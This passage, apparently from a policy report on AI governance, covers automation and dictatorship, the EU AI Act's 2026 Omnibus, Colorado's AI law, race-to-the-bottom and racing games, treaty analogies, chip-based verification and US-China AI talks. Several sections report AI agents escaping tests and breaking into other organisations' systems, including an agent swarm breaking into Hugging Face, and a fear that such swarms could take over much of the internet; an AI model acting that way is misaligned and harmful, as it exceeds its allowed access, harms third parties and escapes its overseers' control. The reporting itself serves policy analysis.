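where s is the share of output that the country reinvests, A is the yearly output from each unit of machinery and d is the share of machinery that wears out each year. Take A as 0.4 and d as 0.1. A democracy that spends 40 per cent of its output on its people and reinvests the rest grows at 14 per cent a year. A dictatorship that spends only 20 per cent grows at 22 per cent. If the two start at the same size, the dictatorship's economy is ten times as large after about 34 years.

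There is a real danger that full automation would favour dictatorship, because a dictator could invest what a democracy spends on its citizens, but this depends on several assumptions. Dictators do not reliably reinvest what they withhold from their people, and many have spent it on palaces or sent it to foreign banks. The Soviet Union invested a larger share of its output than the United States for decades and still fell behind, because planners wasted so much of it. Better planning software might correct some of that waste. The democracy's disadvantage also shrinks if its citizens want a good income more than a fixed share of output. If their real income stayed the same while output grew tenfold, the cost of supporting them would fall from 40 to 4 per cent of output. The first decades would then be the most dangerous, and allies or nuclear weapons might protect a democracy until they passed.

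Domestic law can do much more about the decline of democracy within a country. West Germany's 1949 constitution left most policing to the states, partly because the Nazis had centralised it. A country could similarly divide control of automated police and soldiers, or require several independent officials to approve their use. The European Union has restricted live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025, even though European police could buy much the same software as Chinese police. Boix suggests limits on campaign donations, independent agencies to supervise how governments use personal data, and a grant of capital to every child at birth. The grant would give people an income that did not depend on their work or on each year's budget.

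*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under highly concentrated AI wealth as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very serious consequences. That may be too optimistic under full automation, because laws need people to enforce them. A president who wants to ignore a court today needs thousands of officials and police officers to cooperate, and some may refuse. Machines that obeyed only the president would remove this check, as Kulveit and colleagues also warn. The experience of oil states suggests making rules to prevent this before the new wealth arrives, while governments still depend on workers and taxpayers.

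## Does competition force countries to weaken their AI rules?

Rules made before the new wealth arrives will protect people only if governments keep them even when rival countries have none. Governments that fear losing business or power to laxer rivals may weaken their rules one after another, which is called a race to the bottom. Suppose a safety rule costs a company €8 million a year, and moving abroad would cost it the equivalent of €5 million a year. The company's threat to leave is credible, so its government relaxes the rule until it costs only €4 million. A neighbouring government that hoped to attract the company then relaxes its own rule further. Both countries end up with weaker rules than either wanted, even if the company never moves.

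If AI companies can make such threats, a government can do little on its own. But strict rules have sometimes spread from one place to others, and the reasons they spread suggest which AI rules a government can keep.

### How strict rules can spread

The political scientist David Vogel named this opposite movement the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California began limiting car exhaust in the 1960s, and Congress let it keep stricter limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers did not want to lose California's buyers, so they built cars that met its limits, and other states later adopted those limits too. Vogel noticed that companies sometimes support the spread of strict rules. Once a company has paid to meet a strict rule in a rich market, the same rule elsewhere costs it little and burdens competitors that have not yet met it.

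Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies may apply European Union rules worldwide even if no other government copies them. This requires a large market, a government able and willing to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot move away, and a product that is expensive to make in two versions.

A company can avoid a rule about how it makes something by making it elsewhere, but it can avoid a rule about what it sells only by giving up the customers. If it keeps selling to them, it will sell one version everywhere when extending the rule to other markets costs less than maintaining a second version. Companies responded differently to the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Microsoft offered the main rights under the law to its customers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe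 from its Irish terms of service to its American ones.

### Do the conditions hold for AI?

The EU has about 450 million people, many of them wealthy, so leaving it would be expensive for an AI company. Even one member country can have some influence. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check.

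The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU wherever they are based, so a company cannot avoid the rules by moving its laboratory to Texas. But it can develop a powerful model and use it only for its own research, without offering it to anyone in the EU. As more of the important work happens inside laboratories, control over access to their markets gives governments less control over the technology.

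The cost of running two versions depends on the rule. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, but blocking a feature there can be cheap. In 2024 Meta chose not to release its Llama models that could process images in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

A recent test is the AI Act's requirement that companies mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would do equally well, a secret key and the preceding words determine which one the model uses. Anyone with the key can later look for the resulting pattern. Anthropic decided to watermark text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

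This is an easy case of the Brussels effect. Anthropic reports that watermarking does not noticeably affect quality or speed, so the company loses almost nothing by extending it to the rest of the world. It is still considering other approaches and might limit the watermark to Europe if it found a way. A rule that made a model noticeably worse would give companies a much stronger reason to build a separate European version. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) quotes a consultant who says the Act's transparency notices have already spread beyond Europe, but those also place little burden on companies.

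### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The AI Act became law in 2024, with different parts due to apply at different times. Its strictest rules for ordinary businesses concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, document them and let people oversee them. In July 2026, shortly before most of those rules were due to apply, the EU amended the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, made these main changes:

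| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | The Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
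| Marking AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date, but four more months for systems already on sale |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or images of child sexual abuse | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

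The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. It lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, file simpler paperwork. But it gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

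The main official reason for the delay was that the EU and its members were not ready. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Parliament and the Council concluded that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also wrote that the changes would not lower the level of protection. In most cases that is true of the rules' final content, but people who apply for jobs or loans before December 2027 will lack protections they would otherwise have had.

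The rules for general-purpose models kept to their timetable, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) lists powers that include demanding information, testing a model, requiring a company to reduce risks and having a model withdrawn from the market. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

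On the same day, companies had to start labelling deepfakes and telling people when they are talking to a machine, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Enforcement of earlier bans, such as those on some kinds of social scoring, also began.

It is still unclear how far the Commission will use these powers. It prefers to start with technical discussions with companies. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December, though a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it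 covers incidents during testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. If a government cannot enforce a strict law, keeping it may have much the same effect as repealing it.

### Colorado and the federal campaign

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state with a broad law on how businesses use AI. The law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as by software that unfairly rejects older job applicants. It never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

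Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as hiring. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), but businesses must still disclose their use of such tools, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct their data and ask for a human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Colorado therefore weakened its law considerably but kept some rights for people whom a machine turns down for a job.

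The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress could do this through pre-emption, by passing a federal law that overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the administration singled out Colorado's original Act for criticism in the order. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in January to sue states over their AI laws.

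An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has also relied on persuasion. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the administration pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah to drop their plans for AI legislation. The White House also fought a Republican legislator's bill that covered only the developers of the largest models and capped penalties at $1 million (The Next Web, 2026).

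*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress had still not pre-empted state AI laws by November 2026. The proposals it reviews would in any case leave states free to decide how their own agencies buy AI. Several state laws went ahead despite the campaign. In January 2026 California began requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and New York's governor signed a similar law about a week after Trump's order.

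A California law on marking AI-generated images, video and audio took effect in August. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the law applies to systems available in California with more than a million monthly users, wherever those users live. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. A large AI company could easily afford that but would gain little by breaking a rule so similar to the European one it already has to follow.

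Congress can also end the California effect. In May 2025 it voted to revoke federal permission for California's newest car rules, which would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. Trump signed the measure in June.

### Was competition the cause?

Governments can weaken a rule for several reasons, and each would leave different evidence. If foreign competition is the cause, a government should relax the rules that most handicap its companies against foreign ones, whichever party is in power. If lobbying is the cause, the industries that asked for relief should get it, even from rules that bind their foreign competitors equally. If the law was badly drafted, legislators should fix the parts that nobody can follow, and they would do so even without foreign competition. If a change of government is the cause, the reversal should come soon after an election, even though foreign competition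 has not increased.

The Omnibus fits more than one of these explanations. Late standards are a good reason to postpone rules, but they don't explain why the EU weakened the duty to train staff. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European firms, including Airbus and ASML, also lobbied for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The EU postponed the rules by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others.

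Competition alone would probably have produced a different law. The EU kept its timetable for the most advanced models, which matter most in a contest between great powers, and added new bans. Part of the reason is probably that those rules fall mainly on American companies, so Europe loses little by keeping them. But that also means a region can regulate a technology it doesn't lead. The next deadline will be a better test. The Commission had proposed tying the delay to progress on the standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, poor preparation will no longer explain the delay well.

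Colorado's two laws had the same governor and the same main sponsor, so a change of state government cannot explain the repeal. When Governor Polis signed the first law, he already worried about its effect on the state's technology industry and about a patchwork of state rules, which is a concern about competition between states. The sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the original law "was pretty aggressive". The lawsuit and the federal order added pressure, and nobody can say how much each contributed. But many of the businesses the law covered, such as hospitals and landlords, could hardly have left Colorado to escape it.

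Elections explain the timing of federal AI policy better than foreign competition does. The rivalry with China was already intense when President Biden ordered agencies to oversee AI in 2023, and Trump began undoing that policy after winning the 2024 election. The Senate also rejected the moratorium on state AI rules, even though supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would lose to China without it. Fear of China may still have made the case for deregulation more persuasive to voters and to officials who already wanted it.

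Some officials may regulate AI lightly simply because they want its benefits. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied reports by AI committees in 18 American states and found that the reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks.

The weakening of an AI rule supports the claim that the choice of government is irrelevant only if competition caused it. If the causes were domestic, different lobbying laws or another election result might have saved the rule. Even where competition was the cause, the claim also requires evidence that a government that kept its rules would have suffered enough to give them up later. Neither Europe nor Colorado kept its rules long enough to test this.

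### Towns and schools that refused

Some communities have refused AI projects outright. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that voters sided against data centres almost everywhere. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) describes opponents' objections to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

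A town that rejects a data centre gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but it avoids the noise, and its residents can still use AI that runs on computers elsewhere. The town therefore loses little by refusing, but the refusal has limited effect because the company can build in another town.

Many refusals together could still limit construction. Suppose companies need 30 sites and have 100 suitable ones. If 40 towns refuse, companies can still build as much as they planned elsewhere. If 80 refuse, only 20 sites remain. Sites with enough electricity are much scarcer than empty land, so it may take fewer refusals than expected to cause a shortage. Companies could then build abroad, so the refusals would slow American construction more than they slowed AI.

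Some school districts have also restricted AI. In September 2026 New York City banned elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Education Week (September 2026) covers both decisions in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* These are the country's two largest school districts, but together they teach only about one in forty American public-school pupils.

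School bans on AI are easy to adopt partly because nobody knows whether they sacrifice anything. A Stanford review found only 52 studies that could test whether AI affects learning, and no kind of use helped consistently, according to *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026). A school that turns out to be wrong can also reverse its ban, and it won't quickly lose its pupils to a rival. The bans will hardly reduce demand for AI, since pupils can still use it at home, but they let a community decide how its children spend the school day, which is a real choice even if AI develops just as fast.

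### Does deregulation buy a lasting lead?

National governments have more to lose than towns do. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", which he summarises as "win first, tidy up later". He accepts that national security matters and asks whether deregulation improves it. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down substantially, and the value of the lead outweighs the dangers that the rules would have prevented.

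Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that weakens its rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. On the third, he argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, later help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually encourage countries to deploy systems they cannot control. Rivals would gain the same dangerous capabilities, so each country's haste would endanger all of them.

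His evidence that rules don't slow innovation is weaker. In one pilot programme, 67 per cent of participants said that an American risk management framework had streamlined their work, but that framework is voluntary. He also cites a 15 per cent increase in funding for financial technology firms that joined a "regulatory sandbox". A sandbox lets firms test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed, so we can learn little from its success about ordinary regulation. Rapid growth in European AI investment doesn't support his claim much either, because investment might have grown faster without the AI Act.

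The evidence for the shrinking performance gap also has limits. It comes from a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Two models can seem equally good in conversation even when one is much better at difficult research. Like the comparison of open-weight and closed models, this evidence leaves out unreleased models.

A better argument for deregulation is that fast imitation also makes it dangerous to slow down. If a rival is three months behind, a leader that spends six extra months on safety tests could end up three months behind instead. That could be a serious disadvantage if AI had begun to speed up its own development. But the rival might slow down too, because part of a follower's speed comes from copying the leader, and it would have less to copy.

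Ding's work suggests a different objection. If power comes from using AI throughout the economy, the rules that matter most for competition are the ones for hospitals, banks and factories, where a burden could last for decades. Abiri's point about rivals catching up with the best models does not address this. But rules can also speed up adoption if they make people trust the machines, as safety rules did for air travel.

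Abiri therefore makes a good case against abandoning rules in the hope of permanent dominance, but a weaker one that a leading country can regulate heavily without putting itself at a disadvantage. Many safety measures need not slow development much, because a company can report serious incidents or let outsiders test a model while it works on the next one. But how far a long pause would set the leader back depends mainly on whether the rival pauses too.

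## Can rivals agree to hold back?

If both sides pause, neither loses ground to the other. A government considering a pause therefore has to judge how likely its rival is to pause too, and how badly it would do if it paused alone.

### When holding back pays

Two rival countries can each race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The scores from the earlier game about handing control to AI, where 4 is best, also fit this choice.

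| A country's score | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| If it holds back | 3 | 1 |
| If it races | 4 | 2 |

As before, both countries end up with 2 although both would prefer 3. Trust does not help, because a government would gain by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

The result can change if racing is dangerous for the country that does it. A developer in a hurry might lose control of its own system, and its country would then suffer even if it was well ahead. Suppose this danger lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the average scores are now

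holding back: 3p + 1(1 − p)

racing: 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

Holding back is the better choice once p reaches two thirds. If racing together is dangerous too, so that its score falls from 2 to 1.2, p only has to reach about 29 per cent. A government could then hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race.

These thresholds depend on what governments believe about the danger, and one unworried government is enough to make both countries race. Leaders who think the danger is exaggerated still value racing alone at 4, so they will race. A worried rival that knows this should race too, because it gets more from racing together than from holding back alone.

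Verification can make agreement possible even if neither government is worried. Under the original scores, suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing again, so that both end up with 2. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2q on average, which is less than the 3 each country gets when both hold back if q is more than a half. Inspections also protect the honest country. If q is 80 per cent, cheating is worth 2.4 and being cheated 1.8, so a government does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 25 per cent likely to do the same. But this assumes that the honest country can catch up after discovering the cheating. If a few months of secret work gave the cheat a decisive lead, inspectors who found out afterwards would be of little use.

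### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can take more or fewer precautions, rather than simply race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for any number of competing teams.

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

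A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

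s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Precautions fall as enmity or the number of teams rises. A team that cuts a corner gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has, but it also puts at risk the victory it might have had anyway. With more rivals, that victory was less likely, so the team has less to lose.

The teams take still bigger risks when they know more. If they can all see each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With an e of 1 and a lead of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

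| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the figure from 42 per cent to 23. Adding teams does not always increase the danger. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weak ones take large risks, and if skill matters enough, a weak team seldom wins against many others.

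The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single winner, a single moment of danger and no gain from coming second. Real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from accidents. But companies today also publish their benchmark scores and are often only months apart, which is close to the conditions in the most dangerous row of the table.

The finding about information doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because the teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are and have no agreement to check. An inspector would check whether a rival was keeping to a limit, and might be able to do this without revealing how good the rival's methods were. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes trust harder. They suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and making agreements that let everyone take more precautions than the race would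 allow.

### The ozone layer and germ weapons

Governments have tried to restrain dangerous technologies by treaty, with very different results. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required them to end nearly all CFC production by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund helped them pay for the change.

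The United States had reason to cut CFCs even if other countries did not. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would have cost as much and still brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support limits and could expect to sell the substitutes. Treaty members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

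Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. From about 2013, emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose when they should have been falling. Researchers reported the rise in 2018 and traced roughly half of it to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the substances that the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

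The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it provides for no routine inspections. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty's members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

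Almost every state has joined the convention, and none admits to having germ weapons. The Soviet case shows how easily a state can break a ban that nobody checks. The case also counts against the argument from competition, since the United States held back alone for about two decades and did not suffer for it. Germ weapons are slow and hard to control, and American nuclear weapons deterred an attack. In the terms of the game, the United States lost far less by holding back alone than it would have lost in a fall from 3 to 1.

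### Which treaty would an AI agreement resemble?

| | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention | Limits on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Small once substitutes existed | Doubtful | Possibly very large |
| Who could cheat | Chemical companies | Any state with good laboratories | For now, states and companies with many advanced chips |
| Substitute | Other chemicals | Other weapons | None for many uses |
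| How others can find out | Measuring the air | Spies and defectors | Inspecting chips and data centres |
| How long known cheating lasted before exposure | About five years | More than fifteen years | No agreement yet |

AI resembles CFCs in two ways that could help rivals reach an agreement. A few companies make the essential equipment, and an accident could harm the country that caused it as well as everyone else. But governments had little to gain by making more CFCs than their neighbours, whereas a lead in AI could bring wealth and military power. A data centre can serve a hospital or train a model that finds ways into a rival's power grid, just as a germ laboratory can produce vaccines or weapons, so inspectors would learn very little by only counting the buildings.

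Delays in detecting cheating would also matter more under an AI agreement. Five years of cheating on CFC-11 set back the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, but AI can advance a great deal in that time. ChatGPT was released less than five years ago. An AI agreement would need inspectors who could find cheating within months.

### Could inspectors check a limit on training?

Most proposals start with chips, because training a leading model takes so many of them. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would take 30,000 chips about three months. If each chip with its cooling uses 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw about 42 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A data centre of that size is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company.

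Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. An operator could keep records of its work that it could not alter later, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces on a computer that both sides trusted. If 1 per cent of the pieces belonged to a forbidden training run, checking 69 would give about an even chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 500 would give a more than 99 per cent chance.

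The original game required only an even chance. But sampling works only in data centres that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues also stress that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the necessary tools.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because a limit on computing power gradually stops working as methods improve.

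Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 30,000 chips would need only about 830 two years later, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power, and each reduction would bring more businesses and universities under inspection. Restricting research is even harder because a new method can fit on a few pages.

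Inspectors could instead work inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors on site. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which has since begun working with such evaluators. Inspectors inside a company might notice a breakthrough that needed few chips, which satellites could never detect. But Anthropic invited its evaluators in, and an American or Chinese government would find it much harder to accept a rival's inspectors in laboratories that also work for its army.

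In July 2026 an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026) stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Nobody could run a reliable verification system today, but verification looks feasible for large data centres within a few years if governments pay for the work.

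### The heads of two AI companies ask to slow down

President Trump and President Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard. The agreement seems to have produced little before September, when the heads of two leading AI companies called for something more ambitious.

On 12 September Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

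Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies accept outside evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in training "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He suggests laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

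Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement. Both governments rejected the idea on 14 September. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" A spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI.

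Trump's remark reflects a belief about the scores. If the winner takes everything, racing alone is worth 4 or more, and no reassurance about China would make holding back attractive. Chinese objections are about fairness as well as danger. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong, whom Forlini quotes, thinks Amodei wants to preserve a vanishing American lead. Amodei wants the United States to keep refusing to sell its most advanced chips to China.

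Suppose that, in the game, an agreement froze China's position behind the United States, so that the agreement was worth 2.2 to China instead of 3. If racing alone was worth 2.5, China would again do better by racing, even if its government fully accepted the danger. In the race model, however, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. Chip restrictions might therefore make American companies safer if there is no agreement, but also make an agreement harder to reach. Washington could offer more chips in return for inspections, much as the Montreal fund paid poorer countries to give up CFCs, but Amodei's plan rules that out.

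Critics at home question his motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A company's stake in a proposal is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, even though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

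### The September agreement

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the two governments had already held their first dialogue on AI that month, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

On 23 September Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with promises that every country could accept, such as not using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. If so, at least one leading company has been able to resist competitive pressure that the industry often describes as irresistible. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety must not become an excuse for denying technology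 to others.

The next day Trump received Xi in Washington. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. But on 26 September both governments announced that they would hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. It found no major breakthroughs.

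Such a channel addresses a danger that the game leaves out. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. The channel does not require either country to develop AI more slowly.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the Pacific leaders' summit. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

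The main result on AI concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement extends a narrower 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

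The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the state news agency's report, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for human control of AI. The report does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

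Neither government announced a slowdown or any limit on training. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures between the two men and unresolved disputes over technology. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

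The military understanding was probably easy to reach because it requires governments to give up so little. Generals have their own reasons to want control of their weapons, and the word "involved" could cover anything from choosing each target to pressing a button once at the start. A government could also break the promise secretly. An inspector who examined a drone might not be able to tell whether its software would wait for a person's approval, and an operator could change that software in minutes.

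### A limit that companies could measure

Altman returned to the subject on 30 November with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026).

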